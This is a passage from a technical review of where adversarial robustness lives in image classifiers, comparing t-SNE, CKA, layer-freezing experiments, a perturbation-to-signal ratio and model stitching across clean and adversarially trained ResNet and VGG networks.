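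The single-step training makes this hard to settle. Networks trained against one gradient step sometimes learn to resist that step but remain vulnerable to attacks with more steps. The 200-step evaluation would expose such a failure, so single-step training cannot have made the ImageNet networks look too robust, but it could have made the early modules look insufficient when seven-step training would have succeeded. The bound, the optimiser and the mix of images also changed. The weaker claim that every layer contributes, and earlier layers contribute more, still holds despite these changes. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, which used partial adversarial training, reports the same finding.

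### Clean and adversarial features in t-SNE plots

Siddiqui and Breuel considered two explanations for why retrained late layers can't learn to cope with cleanly trained early layers. An attack might give an image the early features of another class, which no later layers could undo. Or it might produce features that no clean image has, to which the later layers respond unpredictably.

To decide between them, Siddiqui and Breuel plotted the features with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. They took vectors from ResNet-50 after each of four successive blocks. Each vector held the outputs of all the filters at one position in the feature maps, and they sampled 100 positions from each of 1,000 images. In the clean network, clean and attacked images already had different distributions after the first block, and after the fourth the two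 hardly overlapped. In the robust network, the distributions nearly coincided, including the locations of their peaks. Two other plotting methods gave similar pictures.

Siddiqui and Breuel infer that attacks on a clean network create novel features. The attacks that still succeed against a robust network would instead turn the features of one class into those of another. If so, a detector that looks for unusual features could catch attacks on clean networks but not on robust ones.

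The plots show only the effect of ordinary PGD, which raises the loss without optimizing for normal-looking features. The inversions of clean networks by Engstrom and colleagues did imitate another image's features, so the first explanation remains possible for an attack designed to produce such features, at least late in the network.

The gap between two clusters in a t-SNE plot is also a poor guide to how far the features moved, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods, not distances. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) supplements such plots with a numerical comparison of clean and perturbed images.

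### The same question measured with CKA

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, came to nearly the opposite view of where a perturbation first appears. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), an index that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) had proposed for comparing layers. Suppose a layer produces p numbers for each of n images. These form a matrix X with n rows, and the same images in another layer, or attacked versions of them in the same layer, give a matrix Y. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version of the index is

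$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

The matrix XXᵀ lists how similar each pair of images is in the layer's features. The numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and sums the products, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA therefore measures how consistently the same pairs of images are similar in both sets of features. Reordering the features, rotating them, or multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change it. This is useful for comparing networks, because their filters come in an arbitrary order.

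Cianfarani and colleagues compared networks' features for clean images with those for the same images attacked by 20 steps of PGD. They used a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and ResNet-50 on Imagenette and on Imagewoof (ten dog breeds from ImageNet) at 4/255. In the clean networks, CKA between clean and attacked features fell to nearly zero by the last layer, but on Imagenette and Imagewoof it stayed high for up to the first third of the layers, counting every convolution, pooling, activation and normalisation step as a layer. In their appendix, they make the more cautious claim that only the first few layers were unaffected across several Wide-ResNets. In the robust networks, clean and attacked features remained similar until about the last ten layers.

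### Why early CKA values tend to be high

Images with similar pixels usually produce similar first-layer activations, whatever the filters are. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed how much this inflates CKA in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99. The trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 should share many first-layer filters, but their first layers had a CKA of only 0.95.

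Their correction finds the multiple of the pixel-similarity table that best fits each similarity table, then subtracts it. This changed the values to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) reports the same weakness, found by comparing a normally trained network with an untrained one and one trained on random labels. CKA was fairly high in the early layers even though the filters were drastically different.

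The comparison of clean and attacked images is especially prone to this problem. Both sets contain the same photographs, and no colour value differs by more than a few grey levels, so the two similarity tables must be almost identical before the first layer. Both sets then pass through the same network, so a high CKA after a few layers means that the network has not yet magnified the perturbation enough to change which photographs resemble which. Cianfarani and colleagues did not correct for this.

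CKA is also insensitive to features that vary little. Take two uncorrelated features, one with a variance of 10 across the images and one with a variance of 1, and suppose an attack replaces the second with unrelated values of the same variance. CKA is then

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+1^2}\approx 0.99$$

If the second feature carried the class information, no later layer could recover it, yet the index would have dropped by only 0.01. Cianfarani and colleagues knew of this insensitivity and argued that it did not affect their use of CKA. They repeated part of their work with two other indices, but this check covered only comparisons between layers on clean images, not the comparison with attacked ones.

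Standard CKA has another known fault, but it probably doesn't matter here. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated data when features far outnumber images. They do here, since the first layer of ResNet-50 produces about 800,000 numbers per image and a batch had 1,024 images. But Cianfarani and colleagues used the batch-averaging method from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), which they describe as unbiased.

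### How both observations could hold

The two results are compatible because t-SNE and CKA respond to different changes. For example, features might fall into tight groups, with neighbours 0.1 apart, and an attack might shift every vector by 1 in the same direction. A t-SNE plot would then separate the attacked vectors from the clean ones, since each vector's nearest neighbours would all be of its own kind. CKA would still be exactly 1, because it subtracts each column's mean, which removes a shift that all images share.

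Something like this could easily happen in an early layer. A filter that responds to fine pixel alternation outputs almost nothing on a smooth patch of sky or wall. An adversarial perturbation adds such alternation to nearly every image, which raises the filter's average output after a ReLU. The later layers would then receive unfamiliar features, as Siddiqui and Breuel argue, but the images would still resemble one another as before, as Cianfarani and colleagues found. Neither group used both methods on the same network, so this is only a possible explanation.

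In an early layer, a low CKA is more informative than a high one, because similar inputs push CKA upwards. Cianfarani and colleagues found very little similarity between the features of clean and robust networks on the same unperturbed images. On images attacked through the robust network, similarity dropped immediately after the first layer. Low values also need care, because Davari and colleagues drove CKA to nearly zero by moving one class's features away from the rest, yet a single linear classifier still handled both versions with over 90% accuracy. Still, the results from Cianfarani and colleagues fit better with Siddiqui and Breuel than with the idea that early layers are much the same in both kinds of network.

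Cianfarani and colleagues lean towards that idea because of how layers develop during training. After ten of 100 epochs, the first two of the Wide-ResNet's three blocks already had features close to their final ones, in both clean and adversarial training. The later layers kept changing, particularly once the loss on attacked validation images began to rise. The robust network ended with 98.2% robust accuracy on its training images and 44.2% on test images, and they locate this overfitting mainly in the deeper layers. But they compared each network with its own final state, and two networks could both settle quickly on different features. The inflation of CKA values in early layers also makes those layers look settled sooner than they are.

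Some later work also finds that attacks mostly affect the late layers. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that the intermediate features of attacked images in a ResNet-152 still largely match the original class. *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*, a forum post on early experiments with CLIP-based classifiers, used linear classifiers at every layer to detect simple concepts such as colour, and attacks changed their predictions only in the later layers.

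Siddiqui and Breuel found that adversarially training a new back on a clean front doesn't work, although it should if the early features still identify the right class. This is probably because the attack changes along with the back. A perturbation computed against the original network isn't optimized to disturb early features that the original back doesn't use. Once a new back starts to rely on those features, adversarial training recomputes the perturbations against it, and a clean front does little to limit their effect.

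## Every combination of clean and adversarial halves: Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow

When Siddiqui and Breuel trained late layers adversarially on top of clean early ones, the networks were not robust. Whether this combination fails depends on how many early layers stay clean. In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Can Bakiskan, Metehan Cekic and Upamanyu Madhow cut two small networks at every layer and tried every combination of clean and adversarially trained halves. When the first five convolutional layers were clean and the rest were trained adversarially, robust accuracy was 43.10%, compared with 48.38% for a fully robust network. With nine clean layers it fell to 17.45%, and with a few more the adversarially trained half could not learn at all.

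### Two phases of training, with controls

Bakiskan and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and two architectures, a ResNet with 11.2 million parameters and a VGG with 14.7 million. The ResNet has one initial convolution, four stages with four main convolutions each, and a linear classifier. In the first phase, they trained the whole network, either on clean images or adversarially. In the second phase, they split the network at some layer, froze one side, and reset the other to random weights. They then trained the reset side, again either on clean images or adversarially.

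Two choices for the first phase, two for the second and two for the side to freeze give eight combinations. The ResNet has 40 possible cuts and the VGG 26, so the study needed more than 500 retrained networks. Bakiskan and colleagues therefore ran each experiment once and give no error bars.

Four of the eight combinations use the same training method in both phases and serve as controls. Erasing and retraining half a network could change its accuracy regardless of the training images, for example because the optimiser loses its accumulated state, so Bakiskan and colleagues compared networks that differ only in how one half was trained. For instance, the control for a frozen robust front with a clean back is the same front with an adversarially retrained back.

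Retraining alone had little effect on the ResNet's accuracy. The adversarial controls had robust accuracies between 44.79% and 49.07%, close to the original 48.38%, and the clean controls kept their clean accuracy of about 94%. Bakiskan (2022) repeats the study in a doctoral dissertation, *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning*, but calls these effects minimal and no longer subtracts the controls.

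Bakiskan and colleagues handled batch normalisation separately. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a running mean from each feature map, divides by a running standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. In the frozen half, they fixed the scale and shift but let the running statistics keep updating. In the retrained half, they reset all of these. They argue that fixed statistics would have seriously hampered training because clean and attacked images produce differently distributed features.

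A frozen front therefore still changes a little in the second phase. If the front is robust and the new back trains on clean images, the front's statistics drift towards those of clean images. Chen, Hu and colleagues kept more robustness in *CARTL* when they also froze normalisation parameters, so complete freezing might have given somewhat higher robust accuracies here.

All attacks were bounded by ε = 8/255. Training used PGD with ten steps of 2/255, and testing used 100 steps of 1/255 from a random start. The study did not use AutoAttack, but PGD reduced the accuracy of every clean ResNet control to 0.00%, so clean retraining did not by itself hide the gradient from the attack.

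### The mixed ResNets

The fully clean ResNet has 94.53% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, and the fully adversarially trained one has 84.01% and 48.38%. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. In the headings, "robust" means adversarially trained, whether or not the resulting network withstands attack.

| Cut | Robust front frozen, clean back trained last | Clean back frozen, robust front trained last | Clean front frozen, robust back trained last | Robust back frozen, clean front trained last |
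|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 93.85%, 0.00% | 48.80%, 0.51% | 84.36%, 47.59% | 85.62%, 13.44% |
| Before stage 2 | 92.03%, 1.43% | 16.98%, 13.58% | 83.02%, 43.10% | 89.39%, 0.21% |
| Before stage 3 | 89.51%, 12.47% | 51.95%, 29.83% | 72.48%, 17.45% | 91.72%, 0.00% |
| Before stage 4 | 86.18%, 29.34% | 78.61%, 45.81% | Did not learn | 93.75%, 0.05% |
| Before the linear classifier | 84.90%, 45.05% | 83.27%, 49.08% | Did not learn | 94.04%, 0.00% |

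### A clean first stage can support a robust network

Freezing a clean first convolution and training everything after it adversarially gave 47.59% robust accuracy, compared with 48.36% for the control with a robust first convolution. The difference is about the size of the sampling error. First-layer filters look different after adversarial training, but a network can evidently be about as robust without that difference.

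This is probably because later layers can undo the choice of filters. A ResNet of this kind usually has 64 first-layer filters, each applied to a patch of 27 numbers (3 by 3 pixels in three colours). If the filters are varied enough, their 64 outputs contain all the information in the patch, and the next layer can recombine them as if they came from other filters. Bakiskan and colleagues also looked for differences in the structure of the weights and activations, but found no clear pattern that held for both architectures.

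Using a whole clean stage lowers robust accuracy more, though not by much. With the cut before stage 2, robust accuracy was 4.4 points lower with a clean front than in the control with a robust front, which had 47.53%. Freezing the second stage as well lowered it by a further 26 points. That network was also much less accurate on clean images than a fully robust one, at 72.48% compared with 84.01%, so its clean front did not help with clean accuracy either.

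The deepest cut at which the back still learned anything was after the first convolution of stage 3 and its normalisation layer. With that cut, clean accuracy was 57.44% and robust accuracy was 10.84%, barely above the 10% that a constant answer achieves. When the front also included the second convolution of that stage, the network did no better than chance. Bakiskan and colleagues think the perturbation grows so large in the clean layers that later layers cannot learn from the resulting features.

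This can't be the whole explanation at the cut where learning first failed. Stage 3 begins with a block that adds the outputs of two paths, one through two convolutions and one through a shortcut with its own convolution. Bakiskan and colleagues list the shortcut after the main path, a placement they call somewhat arbitrary. The shortcut was therefore still trainable at this cut, as was the normalisation layer at the end of the main path. Training could have set that layer's scale to zero and sent all the information through the shortcut. The back would then have received the clean features from the end of stage 2, from which another adversarially trained back had reached 17.45%.

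So optimisation probably failed as well. Bakiskan and colleagues used the same training settings for every experiment with a given architecture, and a gentler schedule might have let the back learn something. In the same arrangement in stage 2, freezing only the shortcut's normalisation layer lowered robust accuracy from 35.57% to 24.50%, which suggests how useful the shortcut was. Complete failure is less surprising at much later cuts, because inversion experiments have shown that a small perturbation can give a clean network's last feature vector almost any value.

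All the clean fronts in this study came from fully trained networks. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports that the early layers of cleanly trained networks become robust at the start of training and later lose that robustness. That paper concerns natural corruptions such as blur, not adversarial attacks, but its finding suggests that a clean front taken from earlier in training might do better.

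### A robust first stage does not make a network robust

In the opposite arrangement at the same cut, a back trained on clean images behind a frozen robust first stage had only 1.43% robust accuracy. An adversarially trained back reached 47.53%, so the features were good enough for a robust classifier, but clean training did not find one.

Robust accuracy rose as the frozen robust front got deeper, from 12.47% when it ended before stage 3 to 29.34% when it ended before stage 4. Retraining only the linear classifier on clean images gave 45.05%, 3 points below the adversarially retrained control. Shafahi and colleagues found no loss in that case and a sudden drop when they retrained more blocks, whereas the decline here was gradual.

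In *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023) call a front *γ-semirobust* if some function G of its output is γ-robustly useful in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, meaning that G's correlation with the label stays at γ or more under attack. This definition helps to separate the robustness a front makes possible from the robustness a particular back achieves with it.

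The definition requires only that one suitable G exists. Adversarially training a back on a frozen front is a way to search for one. This search succeeded on a clean first stage, so even clean early layers are semirobust in this sense. A failed search, like the one further into the clean network, supports a weaker conclusion, because a better search might have succeeded. Training a back on clean images does not search for a robust G, so it can fail to produce one even when one exists for that front.

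### The half trained last

The last two columns of the ResNet table both describe networks with clean early layers and adversarially trained later layers, but their robustness differs greatly. With a clean first convolution, robust accuracy was 47.59% when the rest of the network was trained after it, and 13.44% when the convolution was trained last. This is probably because the later layers could adapt to the clean filters only in the first case.

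When a whole front stage was last trained on clean images, robust accuracy fell to 0.21%. Extending the clean front deeper into the network raised clean accuracy but did not improve robustness. When only the linear classifier came from the robust network, clean accuracy was 94.04%, almost as high as a fully clean network's.

Training order also mattered for a robust front with a clean back. With the split before stage 3, the combination reached 12.47% when the front was trained first and then frozen, and 29.83% when the front was trained last, under a frozen clean back. With the split before stage 4, the figures were 29.34% and 45.81%. When the front is trained last, the gradient of the adversarial loss passes through the frozen back to the front, so the front can learn to suppress the changes that back is sensitive to. A front trained first cannot do this because the new back does not exist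 yet.

The benefit came with lower accuracy on clean images. At the cut before stage 3, the network with the front trained last had only 51.95% clean accuracy. It kept about 57% of its correct answers under attack, almost the same share as the fully robust network. The network with the frozen robust front and the clean back kept only 14% of its correct answers under attack, but its clean accuracy was 89.51%. Apparently, a two-stage front could protect the clean back only by also discarding much of the information that back needed to classify clean images.

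This arrangement hardly worked at the cut before stage 2. Clean accuracy was only 16.98%, so the network was close to guessing, even though its robust accuracy of 13.58% was higher than 1.43%. The front probably had too few layers to adapt to the frozen back. With three or more stages, the problem largely disappeared. An adversarially retrained extractor under a frozen clean classifier had 49.08% robust accuracy, slightly more than the original robust network.

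The study also includes two versions of a few experiments, which give a rough idea of how much single runs vary. Retraining just the first ResNet convolution on clean images, under a robust back, gave 13.44% robust accuracy in one version and 14.09% in the other. Retraining it adversarially under a clean back gave clean accuracies of 48.80% and 58.34%. Differences of several points between poorly trained networks therefore mean little, but variation of that size could not explain the gap between 47.59% and 13.44%.

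### The same experiments on a VGG network

The VGG has 13 convolutions and no shortcuts. The fully clean network has 92.49% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, and the fully robust network has 79.91% and 42.46%. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Convolutions before the cut | Robust front frozen, clean back trained last | Clean back frozen, robust front trained last | Clean front frozen, robust back trained last | Robust back frozen, clean front trained last |
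|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.46%, 0.00% | 34.98%, 0.67% | 79.53%, 41.93% | 81.71%, 11.95% |
| 2 | 89.99%, 1.77% | 10.27%, 9.95% | 78.16%, 33.45% | 83.85%, 0.01% |
| 4 | 85.87%, 12.65% | 37.22%, 16.10% | Did not learn | 87.34%, 0.00% |
| 7 | 81.61%, 27.11% | 74.91%, 39.34% | Did not learn | 92.45%, 0.00% |
| 10 | 80.51%, 32.38% | 77.72%, 41.67% | Did not learn | 92.84%, 0.58% |
| 13 | 81.15%, 38.51% | 80.61%, 40.53% | Did not learn | 92.93%, 0.00% |

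The main results also hold for this network. A clean first convolution lowered robust accuracy by half a point when the later layers were trained adversarially after it, and by 30 points when it was trained last. Bakiskan and colleagues deliberately used a different optimiser here, so the agreement doesn't depend on a single set of training settings.

However, clean layers did more harm here than in the ResNet. Two frozen clean convolutions lowered robust accuracy by 9 points, and three lowered it to 22.65%. With four, the back no longer learned, whereas the ResNet's back could still learn after nine. The shortcuts inside a frozen ResNet front may explain the difference. They carry less-processed features to the cut, and these may give an adversarially trained back more stable information.

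### A check with AutoAttack

PGD could overstate the robustness of the networks with clean-trained backs. Craig and colleagues measured similar mixed networks with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. They trained a whole network on clean images, then trained it adversarially. They then froze the robust front and restored the last layers to their weights from the clean network. Unlike Bakiskan and colleagues, they did not train the clean back on top of the robust front. The table gives robust accuracies.

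| Network and dataset | Fully robust | Last 4 layers clean | Last 12 layers clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 39.45% | 32.12% | 16.60% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 17.38% | 14.65% | 1.16% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 41.66% | 33.85% | 28.32% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.32% | 4.68% | 0.07% |

On CIFAR-10, robust early layers give real protection when only a few later layers are clean, but less as the number of clean layers grows. On CIFAR-100, the Wide-ResNet lost most of its robustness with only four clean layers, so robustness may not decline as gradually on harder tasks as it did on CIFAR-10.

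Craig and colleagues then trained the backs adversarially, with the robust fronts still frozen. Robust accuracy returned to the level of the fully robust network in all eight cases, on average within nine epochs or fewer. It ended 0.10 to 1.63 points higher, but they report the best of ten trials on the test set, and that selection would produce a small gain by itself.

Craig and colleagues also offer a theorem that a semirobust front makes the later layers robust if consecutive layers share enough information. It doesn't explain much, partly because one of its assumptions comes close to assuming the conclusion. That assumption is that, under every permitted perturbation, each later layer's output agrees with the labels better than the previous layer's output by a fixed margin. In their measurements, clean backs also had about as much shared information as robust ones, and they concede that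 this quantity may not capture everything that matters.

### Whether early layers matter most

Bakiskan and colleagues conclude that all layers contribute to robustness and that the early ones contribute most. Their results for networks with frozen robust early layers seem to contradict this, because robust accuracy stayed near zero until the frozen part included more than the first quarter of the ResNet. Bakiskan and colleagues respond that accuracy is too coarse a measure near zero and that one should look at the loss instead.

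Their example is a task with two labels. Suppose an attack leads one network to give the correct label a probability of 0.49 and another to give it 0.01. Both answers are wrong, so accuracy is the same, but the first network is much closer to a correct answer. Only the cross-entropy loss measures this difference. It is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so it is 0.71 for the first network and 4.61 for the second.

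By this measure, the first layers made the greatest difference. As the number of frozen robust layers at the front increased, the loss under attack fell nearly exponentially, steeply at first and then more slowly. Bakiskan and colleagues found the same pattern in both architectures and infer that the first few layers play a major role.

The same networks can also be compared by accuracy, using data from the appendix. The table below shows how each measure changes as the frozen robust front of the ResNet grows from nothing to the whole network.

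| Layers added to the robust front | Fall in loss under attack | Rise in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution and stage 1 | 18.28 | 1.43 points |
| Stage 2 | 9.04 | 11.04 points |
| Stage 3 | 3.94 | 16.87 points |
| Stage 4 | 4.48 | 15.71 points |
| Linear classifier | 0.69 | 3.33 points |

Ranking the layers by how much they reduce loss gives nearly the opposite order to ranking them by how much they raise robust accuracy. The first convolution and stage 1 account for half of the total fall in loss but only 3% of the gain in robust accuracy. Stages 3 and 4 together account for two thirds of that gain.

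The loss is not a reliable guide here. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. Making the first stage robust lowered the loss from 38.05 to 19.77, but a loss of 19.77 still corresponds to a probability of about three in a billion for the correct class, so the improvement makes little practical difference to an attacker.

The loss can also fall because a network becomes less confident, without becoming more robust. For example, adversarially retraining only the first convolution and its normalisation layer, under a frozen clean back, lowered the loss to 2.38, not far from the fully robust network's 1.63. But clean accuracy fell to 15.04% and robust accuracy was 9.33%, so the network was essentially guessing.

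The loss is also unstable in the controls. Clean VGG networks with a cleanly retrained back had losses under attack between about 57 and 109, while their robust accuracy never exceeded 1%. One of the paper's two loss comparisons subtracts the loss of a mixed network from that of such a control, so part of the difference attributed to robust early layers comes from the control. The other comparison avoids this problem because it uses adversarially trained controls, whose losses are all small.

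Experiments on single layers support the conclusion better. Bakiskan and colleagues froze all but one layer of a robust network, then erased that layer and retrained it on clean images. Robust accuracy stayed well above zero, so they could use this accuracy directly. For the ResNet stages, the table averages the results for the four main convolutions.

| Layer retrained on clean images | Robust accuracy |
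|---|---|
| First convolution | 14.09% |
| One convolution in stage 1 | 18.87% |
| One convolution in stage 2 | 23.13% |
| One convolution in stage 3 | 28.24% |
| One convolution in stage 4 | 35.90% |
| Linear classifier | 45.05% |

Retraining one layer adversarially never lowered robust accuracy below 45.10%, so the damage came from training on clean images. The damage was greatest in the early layers, even though these have far fewer weights than the late ones. But in all these experiments the clean layer was trained last, which is when clean training does the most harm. Training the first convolution on clean images lowered robust accuracy by about 34 points in this test, but by less than one point when the other layers were trained after it. The results therefore show that retraining early layers on clean images can do the most damage to a finished robust network, but not that an early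 layer has to be adversarially trained for the network to be robust.

A single adversarially trained layer does not make a clean network robust. When Bakiskan and colleagues adversarially retrained one layer of an otherwise clean ResNet, robust accuracy never reached 10%.

### The perturbation-to-signal ratio

The explanation that Bakiskan and colleagues give for the importance of early layers is that a perturbation can grow out of control if nothing weakens it early on. To follow its growth, they define a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) for each layer l. If f_l(x) is the layer's output for a clean image x and δ is the perturbation, then

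$$\mathrm{PSR}_l=\frac{\lVert f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x)\rVert_p}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert_p}$$

The numerator is the size of the change the attack causes in the layer's output, and the denominator is the size of the output for the clean image. Dividing the two makes layers of different widths comparable and removes the effect of a layer that multiplies everything by a constant.

Suppose a layer outputs (3, 4) for a clean image and (3.3, 4.4) for the attacked version. The change is (0.3, 0.4), which has an ℓ2 length of 0.5, and the clean output has a length of 5, so the ratio is 0.1. Suppose the next layer outputs (6, 8) for the clean image and (6, 13) for the attacked version. The change now has a length of 5 and the clean output a length of 10, so the ratio is 0.5. The change is ten times as long, but the clean output is twice as long, so the ratio has grown fivefold. In decibels, calculated as 20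 log₁₀ of the ratio, it has risen from −20 to about −6.

Bakiskan and colleagues computed the ℓ2 version of the ratio after every convolution for each image. The ratio grew very large with depth in the clean network, while its growth was limited in the robust network. The gap between the two networks' averages, in decibels, widened rapidly in the early layers and more slowly in the later ones. A gap in decibels corresponds to a factor. For example, if the gap grew from 0 to 10 dB in the early layers and from 10 to 15 dB in the later ones, the clean network's ratio would be about 3.2 times the robust network's after the early layers, and the later layers would multiply that factor by about 1.8.

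This fits the claim that the two kinds of network begin to differ early, but it doesn't fully explain why early layers would matter more. If every layer multiplied the perturbation by a fixed factor, halving it in the first layer would have the same effect on the final output as halving it in the last. One possible reason an early reduction matters more is that a large change in an early layer can switch units on or off and mix the perturbation with the image in a way that later layers cannot reverse.

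The ratio also ignores the direction of a change, even though a small change in features the classifier depends on can cause an error, while a large change in features it doesn't use is harmless. Bakiskan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio is only an approximate measure. It does detect a shift common to all images, and CKA's failure to do so may partly explain why Cianfarani and colleagues found the early layers of clean networks largely unaffected by attacks.

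They nevertheless suggest that quickly calculating the ratio in early layers might reveal more about what a layer does than exhaustively testing the whole network's accuracy. For mixed networks, the ratio would be a poor substitute for those tests because it can be calculated for a front before any back is trained, while robust accuracy also depends on the back. The same robust first stage led to 47.53% robust accuracy with one back and 1.43% with another.

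The second figure also gives reason to doubt defences that put a protective front end before an ordinary classifier. Bakiskan uses the layer experiments to motivate such front ends, including one that pushes its outputs towards extreme values and then rounds them. This front end removes most perturbations on simple image datasets, much like the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST networks, but suitable filters are harder to learn for more complex images.

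## Joining the front of one network to the back of another

In the experiments with retrained halves, the half trained last could always adapt to the other one. Model stitching removes most of this adaptation. It takes two trained networks, freezes the front of one and the back of the other, and trains only a small linear layer between them. If the combined network works, then the back can use features it was never trained on with little more than a change of coordinates.

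### A small convolution between two frozen halves

Let f be the network that supplies the front and g the network that supplies the back, both cut after layer l. The mixed network is

$$h_\theta(x)=g_{>l}\big(T_\theta(f_{\le l}(x))\big)$$

where T is the stitching layer and θ its weights. For convolutional networks, T is usually a 1×1 convolution. At every position in the feature maps, the front produces a vector z with one number per channel. The stitching layer replaces z with Mz + v, using the same matrix M and the same offset v everywhere. It can therefore reorder, rescale and mix channels, but it cannot compare neighbouring positions or apply a non-linear function.

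The stitching layer is small compared with the networks it joins. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. Its first stage has 64 channels, so a stitching layer there has 64 × 64 weights and 64 offsets, or 4,160 parameters. A stitching layer in the last stage, which has 512 channels, has 262,656 parameters.

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched clean and robust networks together in every combination. They trained the stitching layer either on clean images alone or with the adversarial objective

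$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,L\big(h_\theta(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Setting α to 0 gives clean training, setting it to 1 trains only on attacked images, and setting it to 0.5 weights clean and attacked images equally. The attack is computed on the whole mixed network, so the perturbations are tailored to the network being tested.

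Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, which could be cut after any of its eight residual blocks. The two robust networks came from RobustBench. One had 84.59% clean accuracy and 56.66% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, and the other had 80.24% and 52.07%. The main clean network had 90.67% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity repeated each of these experiments three times.

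They measured robust accuracy with a reduced AutoAttack, using only two gradient attacks of 20 steps each. On five published networks, it gave accuracies 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the full AutoAttack did. One of the two attacks does not use the cross-entropy loss, so overconfidence should not defeat both. The main patterns are far larger than the error this attack is likely to introduce, although the paper shows the mixed networks' accuracies only as graphs.

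The halves were not completely frozen, because the running means and variances in batch normalisation kept updating while the stitching layer trained. Freezing these too made practically no difference in preliminary tests with clean training.

### Stitching on clean images

When the stitching layer was trained on clean images, the mixed networks stayed accurate on clean images in every pairing and at every cut. Their accuracy was between that of the two source networks, or above both when both were robust. The back of either kind of network, clean or robust, can therefore classify images using the other kind's features.

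Robust accuracy depended on where the cut was. When the front was clean, no robustness remained at cuts after the first few layers. When the front was robust and the back clean, the mixed network lost its robustness at early cuts and kept it at cuts close to the output. Two robust networks joined also lost their robustness if the cut was in the first half, even though every layer except the stitching layer had been adversarially trained.

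To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity stitched a robust network to itself. An identity stitching layer, which passes its input on unchanged, would reproduce the original network. Clean training moved the layer away from this solution. At almost every cut, clean accuracy rose above the original network's, while robust accuracy fell much as it did when they joined two different robust networks. Starting the layer at the identity instead of at random weights gave very similar results.

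The robustness disappears because the stitching layer trains on clean images, not because the two halves are incompatible. Bakiskan and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained only the first convolution of a robust network on clean images. A stitching layer is weaker than an ordinary convolution, but it can still amplify fragile directions in the features. Training the stitching layer on clean images is therefore a poor way to test whether robustness can transfer from one network to another.

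### Training the stitching layer against attacks

Two robust networks joined by an adversarially trained stitching layer kept both their clean and their robust accuracy at every cut, with a small shift between the two accuracies. The networks came from different research groups that used different training methods, so this compatibility does not depend on sharing one.

The other pairings were less successful:

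| Front | Back | Cut near the input | Cut near the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Another robust network | Both accuracies kept | Both accuracies kept |
| Robust | Clean | No useful robustness, and clean accuracy suffers | Robustness of the front kept |
| Clean | Robust | Some robustness, with clean accuracy kept | No useful robustness |
| Clean | Another clean network | No useful robustness | Clean accuracy kept if α = 0.5, almost no robustness |

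Some of the failed networks had about 10% robust accuracy, no better than giving every image the same label. Balogh and Jelasity checked what share of the test images each network assigned to its most common label. This should be a tenth on CIFAR-10, but with α = 1 some networks gave nearly every image the same label. With α = 0.5, stitching layers at late cuts usually produced networks that classified clean images well but had almost no robustness.

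Joining a clean front to a robust back worked only when the front was very short. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the first few clean layers still contain some robust features. Bakiskan and colleagues had kept most of the robustness with a whole clean first stage, but they trained everything after it adversarially. In the stitching experiment, the back had been trained on a different network's features, and only a few thousand parameters could adapt it to the clean ones. It would therefore probably have lost some robustness even if the clean features contained everything it needed.

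When the front was robust and the back was clean, the cut had to be in the later part of the network. The result at the last of the eight cuts is weak evidence, because only a ReLU, an averaging step and a linear classifier come after it. Adversarially training a stitching layer there is almost the same as adversarially training a new classifier on robust features.

Earlier cuts are more informative. When the cut is after the sixth block, the clean network still supplies the last two blocks, which hold about three quarters of a ResNet-18's weights. Balogh and Jelasity stitched the networks at this point and used inversion to reconstruct images from the output of the last clean block. The reconstructions were recognisable and perhaps better than those from the complete robust network. The two clean blocks had therefore passed on much of the detailed information they received from the robust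 front, even though the clean network's own features do not allow such reconstructions.

Similar patterns appeared in ResNet-50 and Wide-ResNet, and on images of house numbers, clothes and handwritten digits (MNIST), though each of these experiments ran only once. On MNIST, mixed networks with a robust front kept somewhat more robustness. Balogh and Jelasity suggest this is because robust MNIST networks tend to learn thresholding.

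### Class clusters in the late layers

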